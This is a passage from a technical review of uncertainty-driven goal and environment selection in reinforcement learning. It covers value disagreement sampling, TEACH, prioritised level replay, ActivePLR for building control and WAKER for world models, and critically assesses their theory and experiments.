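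Another reviewer said the biggest issue by far was that the Q-functions can agree about a goal even when the agent is bad at it. The rule can then pass over a goal worth practising, as with the half-learned corridor described earlier. The reviewer added that uncertainty about returns is different from uncertainty about how to act, and that the two can even conflict. The reviewer also objected at first that the networks would become identical over time, but withdrew this after learning that each one trains on separate batches.

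### A theoretical argument for uncertain goals

Two reviewers also complained that the method had no theoretical motivation. Tarbouriech, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration*, later supplied one for a related rule, AdaGoal. For each goal, AdaGoal keeps an optimistic estimate D(g) of the number of steps needed to reach it, and an upper bound E(g) on the error of that estimate. It then selects

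the g with the largest E(g), among goals with D(g) ≤ L,

where L is the greatest distance of interest. Once the agent knows that a goal is easy, or that it is too far away, its error bound is small and AdaGoal stops choosing it.

The proof relies on the fact that attempting a goal tends to shrink its error bound. Tarbouriech and colleagues show that the average bound of the chosen goals falls towards zero as episodes accumulate. AdaGoal always picks the goal with the largest bound, so the bounds of all the other goals must fall too, and training can stop once the largest is below a chosen tolerance ε. For an environment with S states and A actions, and a small enough ε, training takes on the order of L³SA/ε² steps, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The result assumes that the agent can return to its starting state at any time.

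Tarbouriech and colleagues tested this version in a small grid with two rooms, where the agent could enter the second room only with probability 0.001. AdaGoal learned to ignore the second room and concentrated on the most distant cells of the first.

For neural networks, they replaced E(g) with the standard deviation of an ensemble and dropped the distance limit, which gives exactly the rule of Zhang and colleagues. This explains why seeking uncertain goals can be efficient, but the guarantee doesn't apply to the neural network version. The proof requires E(g) to be an upper bound on the error, and the standard deviation of three networks' estimates can be small even when all three are wrong.

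### Experiments and reviews

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 18 tasks with sparse rewards. Four used a robot arm to reach, push, slide or lift, nine used a robot hand with 20 action dimensions, three were mazes, and two required a simulated ant to navigate. They trained each method with five random seeds. The main baseline combined hindsight replay with uniformly chosen goals. Three others chose goals by learning progress or a related statistic, and a fifth, GoalGAN, trained a network to generate goals of intermediate difficulty.

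Value disagreement sampling learned faster than the baselines on most of the tasks. The most informative baseline is uniform goal sampling, because it used the same learning algorithm and settings. One reviewer found the two methods hard to tell apart on 6 of the 16 arm, hand and maze tasks, including sliding a puck, turning an egg to a target orientation, and one of the mazes. They were also hard to tell apart on both ant tasks, which leaves a visible gain over uniform sampling on 10 of the 18 tasks. Both methods beat GoalGAN on the ant tasks.

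The reviewer estimated that the method improved performance about threefold when the hand had to move the egg to a target position as well as turn it. In their reply, Zhang and colleagues said that the method helped most on harder tasks. The reviewer found this unclear, because the two egg tasks are very similar and the paper did not explain why only one benefited, and still recommended rejection. Another reviewer worried that, with five seeds and 18 tasks, some of the wins could be due to chance. The meta-review from NeurIPS (2020) was more modest than the paper's abstract, crediting the method with improvement "in some continuous control tasks".

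A reviewer also asked whether the baselines used the same learning algorithm. The paper's appendix suggests that the learning-progress baselines didn't, since they followed published code built on soft actor-critic rather than DDPG. The reviewer pointed to a large performance gap between the two algorithms even with randomly chosen goals, so the margins over these baselines could come partly from the difference in algorithm.

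An ensemble of 3 networks did as well as one of 10 on the maze task, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that the method doesn't need very accurate uncertainty estimates. But sampling goals uniformly did nearly as well as the method in one of the three mazes, so ensemble size could matter less there than it might on a hard hand-manipulation task. They also tested how much hindsight replay contributed in two environments. Disagreement sampling improved DDPG without hindsight replay, but hindsight replay with uniformly sampled goals was already competitive in both.

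Tarbouriech and colleagues later confirmed the advantage of disagreement sampling over uniform goal sampling for pushing and for lifting a box, again with five seeds. They then widened the range of training goals while keeping the test goals on the table. For pushing, the range was 10 times as wide in each direction, so only 1% of uniformly drawn goals fell in the test area. For lifting, it was 5 times as wide, so 4% did. Disagreement sampling helped especially in these conditions, which suggests that it is most useful when much of the goal space is out of reach.

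The results were less favourable in *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which used 20 seeds. In one environment, an agent had to collect a key, unlock a door and pick up a box in the next room. A curriculum could start the agent at any of 81,920 stages, for instance with the door already open, but the test always began with the door closed. Agents trained with value disagreement sampling, or with the other existing curriculum methods in the comparison, learned more slowly than an agent trained directly on the test tasks. In a second environment, each task specified a target position and how precisely the agent had to reach it, and the test used only the highest precision. The existing methods were still selecting tasks that required less precision late in training.

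Unlike value disagreement sampling, the two new methods in the study used information about the target tasks, the ones that matter to the developer. Value disagreement sampling is designed to train competence across the whole goal space, so it does not prioritise those tasks. This is a disadvantage whenever they are a small part of the space.

### Query the Agent

Value disagreement sampling measures the uncertainty of networks that the agent doesn't use. *Query the Agent* (Alverio, Katz and Barbu, 2022) argues that these networks can drift away from the agent's own, so that their disagreement no longer reflects what the agent doesn't know. It also objects that the method draws candidate goals from the entire goal space, including places the agent has never seen. The second objection matters for a robot in an unknown building, but less for a developer who controls the simulator and already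 has the full range of settings.

Query the Agent uses three critics that train the policy directly. Each critic has a small extra layer that predicts the next state from the critic's last internal representation. The method measures uncertainty as the standard deviation of the three predicted states, averaged over eight random actions. Alverio and colleagues reason that a critic needs a good representation of the next state to predict returns well, so disagreement about that state should indicate where the critic itself is weak.

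The candidates are goals from the agent's stored experience. The algorithm rescales their uncertainties u to lie between 0 and 1 and chooses each goal with probability proportional to max(m·u + b, 0). With the published settings, m = 626 and b = −591, the probability is zero unless u is above about 0.94, so only goals nearly as uncertain as the most uncertain one are eligible. When the agent reaches its goal, it receives a new one in the same episode. A separate filter removes candidates for the first goal if their predicted returns are very low, because they may be unreachable.

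The method can also use uncertainty to decide which past steps the agent learns from. Prioritised experience replay samples stored steps more often if the critic's prediction error on them was large. Alverio and colleagues replace that error with the uncertainty estimate, then apply hindsight relabelling as usual. Because this sampling over-represents uncertain steps, they weight each sampled step to gradually correct the bias during training.

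Query the Agent was tested in two families of mazes with 12 seeds, counting the steps until the agent succeeded in every evaluation. It needed significantly fewer steps than MEGA, a method that picks goals in rarely visited places, although the gap narrowed in the longest mazes. Value disagreement sampling was competitive in the shortest mazes but failed to solve many of the longer ones. Hindsight replay with uniform goals never reached the test goal in the time allowed. Weighting replay by uncertainty improved results further in longer mazes, while ordinary prioritised replay made no significant difference.

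When Alverio and colleagues replaced disagreement about the next state with disagreement about returns, performance became much worse. They explain that predictions of returns are noisier because a return depends on everything that happens later. Another possible reason is that all three of their critics learn from the same target, calculated from two of the critics chosen at random. Sharing a target pushes the critics' values together and removes some of the disagreement that separate targets would preserve. The result is therefore evidence against return disagreement in their design, but weaker evidence against the version of Zhang and colleagues, where each network has its own target.

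Alverio and colleagues also added small amounts of random noise to the uncertainty estimates, and performance collapsed. They conclude that the agent's success depends on precise estimates. However, the narrow range of eligible goals may have made the method unusually sensitive to noise. If they added the noise after rescaling, the largest standard deviation they used, 0.05, was almost as wide as that range.

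In all the mazes, a dot moves in two dimensions and the next state is little more than its position, so the results don't show how well the method works in scenes with irrelevant moving objects.

### TEACH: one value function over time

Chaudhary and Behera (2026), in *TEACH*, do without an ensemble. Their method follows a single Q-function during training and picks the goals for which its predictions have recently changed the most. For each goal, they calculate a *confidence score* C(g), the predicted return averaged over states from the agent's stored experience. They then take the variance of the last n scores:

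δ(g, t) = (1/n) Σₖ (Cₖ(g) − C̄(g))²,

where k runs over the last n time steps and C̄(g) is the average of those n scores. The experiments use n = 10 and a fixed set of 1,000 goals drawn at the start. According to the algorithm, the chance of selecting a goal is proportional to δ, though the description of the experiments has the goal with the largest δ chosen every time.

The score favours different goals from those an ensemble would pick. In the half-learned corridor, the predicted return keeps rising with practice, so TEACH selects it even if an ensemble's members would agree on its current value. For the door that opens at random, the prediction settles and TEACH moves on to other goals. If the single critic has always predicted −30 for an unexplored room, its predictions have zero variance, however wrong they are. TEACH is closer to measuring learning progress than epistemic uncertainty,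 although Chaudhary and Behera describe the goals it selects as highly uncertain.

TEACH can also rank noise above learning. A score that climbs steadily from −40 to −22 over ten measurements has a variance of 33, but one that alternates between −24 and −36 has a variance of 36, so TEACH would rank it slightly higher. The variance includes such fluctuations in full, although Chaudhary and Behera argue that using ten measurements filters them out. They also tested a smoothed Q-function, which improved results when the arm had to lift a box, worsened them when it had to push one, and otherwise made little difference.

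The theoretical support is also indirect. The extended preprint of *TEACH* (2025) considers a policy that chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where the temperature τ controls how random the choice is. After a small update ΔQ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is approximately

KL(new policy ‖ old policy) ≈ (1/2τ²) · average of Var_a(ΔQ),

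with the average taken over states and goals. The variance here is across *actions*. If an update raises the value of every action by the same amount, the preferred action stays the same and the divergence is zero. The TEACH score, by contrast, is a variance across *time*, and it would rise in that case. So the derivation shows that uneven changes in Q-values go with changes in the policy, but not that the goals with the highest TEACH scores are those where the policy is changing most.

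The experiments covered 11 tasks (four with the arm, four with the hand and three mazes) with seven seeds. Chaudhary and Behera compared TEACH with uniform goal sampling, value disagreement sampling and two other methods that rely on value estimates, ProCurl and SPaCE. ProCurl picks goals that are neither too easy nor too hard according to the estimates, and SPaCE picks goals whose estimated value has changed noticeably. They reimplemented ProCurl and SPaCE on DDPG with hindsight replay, which avoids the mismatch between learning algorithms in the earlier comparison.

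They report that TEACH learned faster than all four alternatives on both the mazes and the hand tasks. They show the results as curves and give no table of final scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. No method got much above 35% success at rotating a pen. Each point on a curve comes from 20 test episodes per seed, or 140 in total. At a true success rate of 50%, random variation in those episodes alone gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so small gaps between curves may be due to chance.

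The result is reasonable evidence that goal selection on these tasks doesn't require an ensemble, since a method with one Q-function did at least as well as one with three extra networks. It doesn't show that change over time is a better signal than disagreement. TEACH also uses the agent's own critic instead of separate networks, averages over many states instead of using only the starting state, and keeps the same candidate goals throughout, and any of these differences could account for part of the gain. A fairer test would calculate both scores from the same networks, states and candidates. An ensemble can also flag an unreliable prediction about an environment before the agent has trained on anything like it, which TEACH can't do.

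## Generating environments by following the gradient of uncertainty

Value disagreement sampling scores a list of candidate goals and picks one of them. When the environment parameters are continuous, such as temperature or wind speed, an algorithm can search more directly by calculating how a small change in each parameter would alter the agent's uncertainty, then adjusting the parameters step by step to increase it. In *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control*, Jang, Yan and colleagues (2024) did this with ActivePLR and tested it on heating and cooling a simulated building. ActivePLR builds on prioritised level replay (PLR), the store of past levels mentioned earlier.

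### Prioritised level replay

Many simulators generate each level from a number, the seed, and offer no other control. An algorithm can regenerate the maze from seed 4,071, for example, but can't specify a maze with longer corridors. The method in *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) is designed for such simulators. It estimates how much the agent would learn from replaying each level it has already played.

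The estimate comes from the critic's errors. At each step t, the temporal-difference error

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

compares the critic's forecast with the reward that followed plus the forecast for the next state. The level's score is

S = (1/T) Σ_t |Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^{k−t} δ_k|,

where T is the number of steps in the episode and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later errors lose weight. This is the average size of the critic's error in that episode.

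Jiang and colleagues expect low scores both for levels the agent has mastered and for levels far too hard for it, because the critic can predict the outcome of each. Scores should be high where the agent's results are still changing. In the half-learned corridor from earlier, a critic that predicts 0.5 is off by 0.5 at the start of every episode, so the corridor scores high even if several critics would agree on that prediction. The door that opens at random also scores high, because the critic's error includes the randomness of the outcome.

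When the algorithm replays a level, it chooses stored level i with probability

P(i) = (1 − ρ) · (1/rank_i)^{1/β} / Σ_j (1/rank_j)^{1/β} + ρ · (c − C_i) / Σ_j (c − C_j).

Here rank_i is level i's position when scores are sorted from highest to lowest, c is the number of episodes so far, and C_i is the episode in which the agent last played level i. The constant β controls how strongly the rule favours high scores, and ρ is the share of replays that depends on time since last use. With β = ρ = 0.1, the settings for the main video-game experiments, the second-ranked level has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰ in the first term, about a thousandth of the top level's. About 90% of replays therefore go to the top level, which then gets a new score and may drop in rank. The remaining 10% keep old scores from going out of date. Jiang and colleagues found gains only when the rule used both terms.

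When PPO agents trained on 200 levels of each of 16 video games, prioritised level replay raised their average return on new levels by 28% compared with uniform sampling, with a statistically significant gain in 10 of the games. In a family of grid mazes, an agent trained with prioritised replay on 6,000 levels did better than a uniformly trained agent with access to all of the roughly 4 billion. The algorithm also moved to harder mazes over time, without any information about their difficulty.

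A year later, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, changed the method so that the agent learns only from replayed levels. The algorithm still scores new random levels but doesn't update the policy on them. They also replaced the critic's error with an estimate of regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own. They proved that if training reaches an equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the level selector can gain by changing strategy alone, this *robust* version has the smallest possible worst-case regret. The proof doesn't show that training will reach one. In a car-racing simulator, agents trained on random tracks and then drove on copies of 20 Formula One circuits. The robust version did significantly better than the original despite making half as many updates.

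*Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* still use replay, choosing stored levels by score and time since last use. However, as *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* acknowledges, replay depends completely on the quality of the levels the generator proposes. ActivePLR replaces the random generator with a search.

### The gradient search

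Jang and colleagues assume that the environment parameters θ are part of what the agent observes at the start of an episode. They write the initial state as s₀ = [θ, s̄₀], where s̄₀ is everything else, such as the indoor temperature and the date. The critic takes s₀ as input, so its predictions depend on θ. Running it C times with dropout gives a variance L([θ, s̄₀], φ), where φ again stands for the network's weights. The search maximises

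O(θ) = L([θ, s̄₀], φ) − κ‖θ − θ₀‖,

where θ₀ describes normal conditions, ‖θ − θ₀‖ is the distance from them, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. Each step of the search is

θ_{i+1} = θ_i + η∇_θ O(θ_i),

with step size η. Training a network normally uses the gradient to adjust φ while the inputs stay fixed. Here the weights stay fixed and the same calculation adjusts part of the input.

The gradient of the distance always has length 1, so the penalty pulls the search back towards normal conditions with strength κ everywhere. Starting from normal conditions, the search moves outwards only while the variance rises by more than κ per unit of distance. With κ = 0.5, the search moves further from normal weather if the variance rises by 0.8 per unit, but not if it rises by 0.3. The right κ depends on the scale of the rewards and the parameters, since multiplying all rewards by 10 would multiply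 the variance by 100.

The user also sets an upper and a lower limit for each parameter. The algorithm enforces these limits with multipliers, penalties that grow while a parameter is outside its limits. It updates θ and the multipliers by the extragradient method, which takes a trial step, calculates the gradient there, and uses that gradient to take the real step from the original point. This makes the search more stable when two sets of variables are optimised in opposite directions.

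Each episode of ActivePLR then goes as follows:

1. Decide at random whether to replay a stored environment. The probability is the number of stored environments divided by a constant N (100 in the experiments), so replay becomes more common as the store fills up.
2. For a replay, choose an environment by the rule above. Otherwise, run the gradient search for 91 steps, with ten dropout passes per variance estimate.
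3. Train the agent in the chosen environment with PPO.
4. Store the environment, with the critic's average error during the episode as its score.

ActivePLR therefore uses uncertainty to choose which new environments enter the store, and the critic's measured error to choose which stored ones to replay. Unlike robust prioritised level replay, it also trains on new environments. Jang and colleagues tried combining the two methods and got worse results. *ActiveRL* is ActivePLR without the store, so every training environment comes from a new gradient search.

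The search avoids one problem with dropout described earlier, that its variance may not shrink as data accumulate. Within a single search, the algorithm compares settings of θ using one fixed network, so the variance only has to rise toward settings the agent has experienced less. But the balance between variance and penalty can change during training for reasons unrelated to what the agent has learned. Jang and colleagues chose dropout because it is simpler than an ensemble and needs less computation. They did not test whether its variance was higher in weather that the agent had not experienced.

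### The building-control experiment

The simulated building has one storey, five zones and a floor area of 464 square metres. Every hour, the agent sets the temperatures at which heating and cooling switch on. Its reward is always zero or negative, with one penalty for electricity use and another for discomfort. The discomfort penalty applies only when people are present and a standard formula predicts that more than 20% of them would be dissatisfied.

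Normal weather is a recorded year of Arizona weather with random noise added. The five environment parameters shift the average outdoor temperature, humidity, wind speed, wind direction and sunlight. Jang and colleagues trained each agent for 3 million steps, or about 340 simulated years, and repeated each method five times. They then tested the agents in normal weather and in five extreme climates they had designed by hand: a hot drought, a wet and windy storm, a humid heatwave, a cold snap and erratic weather.

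ActivePLR's reward was 9% better in normal weather than that of ordinary PPO training, which used normal weather only, and 3% better across all six climates. ActivePLR did significantly better than all the baselines in three of the five extreme climates and was competitive in the other two. Both ActivePLR and ActiveRL had 15% fewer days with uncomfortable conditions than ordinary training.

To approximate the move from simulation to a real building, Jang and colleagues also ran the simulator in 15-minute steps instead of hourly ones, though the agents still acted once an hour. The middle column of the table below converts the reported percentages into penalties, scaled so that a simple rule-based controller's penalty is 100.

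| Training method | Penalty in normal weather | Loss of reward in the finer simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 84 | 8.5% |
| Domain randomisation | 91 | about 7% |
| Robust prioritised level replay | 91 | about 7% |
| ActiveRL | similar to ActivePLR | 6.1% |
| ActivePLR | 76 | 3.1% |

Each loss is an average over the six climates, relative to the same method's reward in the hourly simulation. Ordinary PPO lost the most but still had a higher reward in the finer simulation than domain randomisation or robust replay.

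Hand-designed climates may be unrealistic, so the appendix adds a test based on 120 recorded weather patterns from across the United States. Jang and colleagues treated each place's weather as the Arizona recording plus a random process:

x_{t+1} = m·x_t + b + noise,

where x_t is the difference from Arizona at hour t. They fitted m, b and the size of the noise separately for each weather variable and each place. ActiveRL earned more than every baseline on all 120 patterns, with a median advantage of 5% over ordinary PPO and 24% over the rule-based controller. It also did very slightly better than ActivePLR. Domain randomisation and robust replay again did worse than ordinary PPO.

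### What could explain the gains

The advantage over ordinary training is modest, at 3% overall. It is larger in normal weather, at 9%, which is unexpected for a method meant to protect against extremes. If the six climates counted equally, the average gain in the five extreme ones would be just under 2%, though the true figure depends on the size of the penalties in each climate. The experiments may show mainly that some variety in training helps an agent in ordinary conditions.

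Both ActivePLR and ActiveRL did much better than domain randomisation, but that comparison may exaggerate the value of uncertainty. Domain randomisation drew each parameter uniformly between wide limits (−31.05 and 60.7 °C for temperature). If these limits apply to the yearly average, which the parameter changes, more than a fifth of the random environments would average over 40 °C. Jang and colleagues suggest that unrealistic weather explains the poor results of domain randomisation and robust replay, which draws its new environments in the same way.

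A low N may also have handicapped robust replay. The appendix lists N = 10 for prioritised level replay, compared with 100 for ActivePLR. If the robust version also used 10, it would have stopped generating new weather after storing ten random patterns, probably within the first tenth of training.

Unlike domain randomisation, ActivePLR looks for weather the agent is uncertain about, and the penalty keeps it close to normal weather. Jang and colleagues tested the penalty in ActiveRL by varying κ from zero upwards. Stronger penalties generally improved results in both normal weather and extreme climates, although they had expected an improvement only in normal weather and worse results in extreme climates. The main experiments used κ = 0.5, the largest value in their search for good settings.

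The penalty could therefore plausibly explain much of the advantage over domain randomisation. It can't fully explain the advantage over ordinary PPO, since an extremely strong penalty would make the two methods the same. The experiments lack a comparison with random weather drawn close to normal conditions, at about the same distances as the weather that ActivePLR generated. If training on such weather worked as well, the search for uncertainty would add nothing. This is a serious possibility, because easy random terrain alone achieved so much in the robot benchmark of Gilewicz and colleagues.

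The test of the step size η also suggests that the agent may not need to move far towards higher uncertainty. Smaller steps improved results in all the climates, but reducing η from 0.001 to 0.0001 made no difference to learning. The algorithm uses Adam, an optimiser that typically moves each parameter by about η per step, so 91 steps of 0.0001 move it by only roughly 0.01 of a unit. This evidence is only suggestive, because the pseudocode starts each search where the last one ended, so small moves could add up over many episodes.

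The critic's variance at the start of an episode also mostly concerns the next few hours, whereas the environment that the search generates lasts a year. Jang and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.8, so a reward 24 hours ahead counts for 0.8²⁴, or about 0.5%, of its value. For an episode that starts in winter, the search could choose a hot year because the critic is uncertain about one hot winter day, even if the agent would struggle most in summer.

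ActivePLR's most distinctive result is its small loss in the finer simulation, but uncertainty alone doesn't explain it. ActiveRL, which relies entirely on the gradient search, lost 6.1%, only about one percentage point less than domain randomisation. ActivePLR adds the store, which ranks environments by the critic's measured error, and this cut the loss to 3.1%. Jang and colleagues suggest that this error, which comes from actual episodes, is a less noisy guide than dropout variance. The store gave no such benefit to robust replay, so it may help only when the stored weather is realistic. The finer simulation also kept the same building and simulation software, so it is a weak substitute for a real building.

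The result on 120 weather patterns is broader, but the patterns are not independent trials because the same few trained agents were tested on all of them. An agent that happened to train well could have an advantage everywhere. The simulated weather also only approximated each recording, since a constant average difference from Arizona can't represent a place with much colder winters but similar summers.

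All these results come from one building and one type of task. Jang and colleagues could not run SAMPLR, a variant of prioritised level replay from *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022), because it resets the simulator at every time step. At about three seconds per reset, that would have taken 104 days.

### Where the method applies

Gradient search needs continuous parameters, such as temperature, because it adjusts them in small steps. It can't add a fraction of a wall to a maze. Jang and colleagues propose converting categories into continuous variables as future work.

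As with ensemble disagreement, the parameters must also affect the critic's input. Outdoor temperature does, but wall insulation usually doesn't, so its gradient would be zero unless the developer supplied θ separately. *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of information can also help the agent. Agents trained on randomly chosen houses controlled new houses better if they also received facts such as the floor area and year of construction.

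Where these conditions hold, the search needs little computation. With 91 steps and ten dropout passes per step, it takes 910 passes through a small network, or about twice that if the trial steps are included. The episode that follows takes 8,760 steps of a building simulator. Gradient search could help more with dozens of parameters, where random draws rarely find a useful combination, but Jang and colleagues tested it with only five.

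### The claim to be first, and later work

*Prioritized Level Replay* tested three ways of scoring levels by the uncertainty of the agent's policy. One was the entropy of its action probabilities, which is high when the policy spreads its choices over many actions. The others used the probability of the most likely action and its lead over the next. All three helped in some games and made no difference or did harm in others. Because of these tests, Jang and colleagues' later statement that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had previously used neural network uncertainty in unsupervised environment design is true only in a narrow sense.

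Value disagreement sampling, also from 2020, is a closer precedent because it used an ensemble of value functions to choose goals. *Prioritized Level Replay* cites it and notes that it needs knowledge of the environment's structure to propose candidate goals. *SINERGYM* (2024), the paper on the building-control software, lists in its references a May 2023 master's thesis by Jang with the same title as the ActivePLR paper, so the work is slightly older than its publication date but still later than both precedents.

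A more defensible claim is that ActivePLR introduced gradient ascent on a critic's uncertainty to generate whole environments. Jang and colleagues also claim to be the first to optimise environment parameters directly by gradient ascent. They contrast their method with earlier ones that relied on evolution, resampling or a separate network trained to propose environments.

ActivePLR appears to have no published replication, and recent research on environment design has mostly pursued other approaches. *TRACED* (2025) compared its method with domain randomisation, robust prioritised level replay and two level generators, one that edits existing levels and one that uses a diffusion model, but not with ActivePLR. *PACE* (2026) describes the field's focus shifting during 2024 and 2025 from how to generate environments to whether the scores used to rank them reflect real learning. ActivePLR's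 experiments do not settle whether dropout variance reflects real learning.

In building control, Boitel and Zhang (2026), in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, also refine candidate environments by gradient steps, but without using the agent's uncertainty. Their method, NOMAD-RL, varies 25 properties of a heated room and its heat pump. It draws settings at random and then adjusts them to increase

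U(θ) = J_θ(π) − a·C(θ) − b·log p(θ),

where J_θ(π) is the agent's return, C(θ) is a penalty for physically implausible or uncontrollable rooms, and p(θ) is the probability of the setting under the current training distribution. The constants a and b weight the last two terms. Unlike ActivePLR, NOMAD-RL favours rooms where the agent already does well, provided that they are plausible and have been rare in training.

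The resulting agent cost 8.7% more to run than an ordinary PPO agent in the standard room, but 51.4% less in a room with different properties. This trade-off between normal and changed conditions is much clearer than in the ActivePLR results. Boitel and Zhang's comparison included only one changed room and no uniform domain randomisation, so their study doesn't show how much the plausibility penalty contributed.

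*ADAPT* (2026) handles changes of climate by learning a model of the building rather than by choosing training environments. It tested transfer between summer and winter and between Stockholm and Arizona, and found its method more robust than the baselines. *Building2Building* offers a better setting for a new test of ActivePLR, with 6,000 simulated buildings that vary in climate, size and insulation. In its experiments, the training buildings were chosen at random, and the agents controlled most new houses well but failed badly in a few. A method that finds uncertain environments should be most useful for such houses, if its uncertainty estimates can identify them.

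## Choosing environments where a world model is least accurate

The methods described so far train an agent for a reward that the developer has already specified. Without a reward, a critic has no returns to predict, but a world model can still learn to predict how the environment responds to actions. An estimate of the world model's errors can then guide the choice of environments. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) introduces a method based on this idea, WAKER (Weighted Acquisition of Knowledge across Environments for Robustness).

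Training has two phases. The agent first explores many environments without any reward, and a world model learns from what happens. Later, the developer supplies a reward, such as one for sorting blocks by colour, and a policy learns the task entirely from episodes that the model generates. The tasks are unknown during exploration, so the model needs to be accurate in every environment.

### From prediction error to regret

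WAKER's theoretical argument is that a policy trained inside the model can't have much regret if the model's predictions are accurate enough.

The world model compresses the history of images and actions into a *latent state*, a short list of numbers. Its learned dynamics T̂ then predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. To compare T̂ with the true dynamics T, Rigter and colleagues use the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any event. It is 0 if they agree exactly and 1 if their predictions never overlap. Let e_θ(π) be the average distance over the situations that policy π visits inside the model of environment θ. Let J_θ(π) be the policy's true expected return and Ĵ_θ(π) its return in the model. The argument then goes as follows:

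1. A standard result, the simulation lemma, limits how wrong the model can be about any policy's return. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, then |Ĵ_θ(π) − J_θ(π)| ≤ 2γ/(1−γ)² · e_θ(π).
2. Let π\* be the best policy in the real environment and π̂ the best policy in the model. In the model, π̂ does at least as well as π\*, so the regret J_θ(π\*) − J_θ(π̂) is at most [J_θ(π\*) − Ĵ_θ(π\*)] + [Ĵ_θ(π̂) − J_θ(π̂)]. This is the amount by which the model underrates π\* plus the amount by which it overrates π̂.
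3. Applying the lemma to both amounts gives regret ≤ 2γ/(1−γ)² · [e_θ(π\*) + e_θ(π̂)].
4. Both policies depend on the reward, which is still unknown. Rigter and colleagues therefore define an exploration policy π_e that seeks out the largest average error. Neither e_θ(π\*) nor e_θ(π̂) can exceed e_θ(π_e), so regret ≤ 4γ/(1−γ)² · e_θ(π_e) for every possible reward.
5. This holds in each environment, so the largest regret over all θ is at most the same constant times the largest error over all θ.

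Reducing the largest error therefore lowers the upper bound on the worst regret. The proof assumes that reinforcement learning can find the best policy inside the model for any reward and environment. Rigter and colleagues consider this reasonable because the model can generate unlimited practice, although actual training only comes close to the best policy.

The proof also assumes that the latent state captures everything relevant in the agent's history, so that exact latent dynamics exist. This condition is strict because two environments that look the same at first but behave differently would need different latent states from the start.

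The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, the constant is 39,600, while no policy can have a return above 100, so the bound is uninformative unless the average error is below about 0.0025. It gives a reason to target the largest error instead of the average, but it can't be used to predict how much a given improvement in the model will help.

### The algorithm

The true dynamics are unknown, so WAKER estimates the error from the disagreement of an ensemble. Ten networks each predict the next latent state, and the score is the variance of their predictions, averaged over an imagined episode. The algorithm repeats these steps:

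1. With probability 0.2, draw θ at random from the full range. Otherwise, choose an environment the agent has already visited, with probability proportional to exp(score/η). This is a Boltzmann distribution, and a lower temperature η favours high scores more strongly.
2. Run the exploration policy in that environment and store the episode.
3. Train the world model and the ensemble on the stored episodes.
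4. Starting from latent states in stored episodes, have the model imagine 15 steps of the exploration policy.
5. Use the disagreement in each imagined episode to update the score of the environment it came from.

By default, the exploration policy comes from Plan2Explore, an earlier method that trains a policy on rollouts simulated by the world model to reach states where the ensemble's predictions disagree. WAKER therefore uses this disagreement to choose both actions and environments.

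The imagined episodes start from real ones, so WAKER can't score an environment before the agent has visited it. The agent reaches new environments only through the random draws. But scoring takes no simulation steps, unlike scoring in the replay methods that Gilewicz and colleagues tested. Plan2Explore uses the ensemble and the imagined episodes anyway, so the scores add little computation.

Berger and colleagues found that disagreement fades in similar models, and short imagined episodes may also limit this fading. Khan and Šiljak's results with a different model suggest that even fifteen steps may be too many.

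### The largest error or the fastest fall

Rigter and colleagues tested two scores. WAKER-M uses the *magnitude* of the estimated error, as the bound suggests. WAKER-R uses its *rate of reduction*, a form of learning progress, which could avoid running episodes in environments where the error is large but no longer falling.

Single estimates are noisy, so both variants smooth them heavily. Each new estimate moves an environment's running average 0.01% of the way towards it, so the average takes nearly 7,000 updates to move halfway to a new level. WAKER-M then subtracts the mean over all environments and divides by the standard deviation. WAKER-R measures how far each average has fallen over 10,000 simulation steps, smooths the result, and divides by the mean absolute change. The temperature is 1 for WAKER-M and 0.5 for WAKER-R.

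An invented example with three environments shows how differently they can choose. The probabilities apply to episodes that don't use a random draw.

| Terrain | Estimated error | Recent fall in error | Chance under WAKER-M | Chance under WAKER-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.10 | 0.00 | 7% | 2% |
| Gentle hills | 0.30 | 0.06 | 14% | 87% |
| Steep hills | 0.80 | 0.03 | 78% | 12% |

In the experiments, WAKER-M sampled complex environments more often than simple ones from early in training onwards. WAKER-R's sampling varied between tasks. With a walking robot, it sampled all terrain about equally for 2 million steps, then shifted towards steeper terrain. With block pushing, it began with the largest arenas and the most blocks, then gradually sampled a wider range. So choosing environments where error is falling doesn't necessarily move training from easy environments to hard ones.

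### Results in the worst environments

The agent saw four simulated worlds as small images. In two of them, a walking or hopping robot crossed hills, and θ set the hills' height and spacing. In the other two, Clean Up and Car Clean Up, a point-shaped robot or a car pushed coloured blocks to goal areas. There, θ set the size of the arena and the number and colours of the blocks. Each run took six days on one graphics processor and used 7.4 to 8.2 million simulation steps. Rigter and colleagues then trained policies for 14 tasks inside the finished world models.

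They tested each policy in 100 random environments and averaged its results over the worst 10, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). They compared the method with three other ways of choosing environments. *Gradual expansion* drew a new environment from the full range 20% of the time and otherwise stayed with those already seen. The other two relied on an expert's knowledge of which environments are hardest. One always used the hardest, and the other drew from the hardest group 80% of the time and from the full range otherwise.

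The table gives averages over five seeds, with Plan2Explore as the exploration policy. Sorting scores are the share of blocks in the right place, and the other scores are returns.

| Selection method | Sorting blocks | Sorting blocks with a car | Walking on terrain | Hopping on terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAKER-M | 0.711 | 0.894 | 818 | 342 |
| WAKER-R | 0.643 | 0.815 | 805 | 301 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.397 | 0.665 | 749 | 279 |
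| Gradual expansion | 0.426 | 0.641 | 741 | 268 |
| Mostly the hardest group | 0.482 | 0.624 | 792 | 346 |
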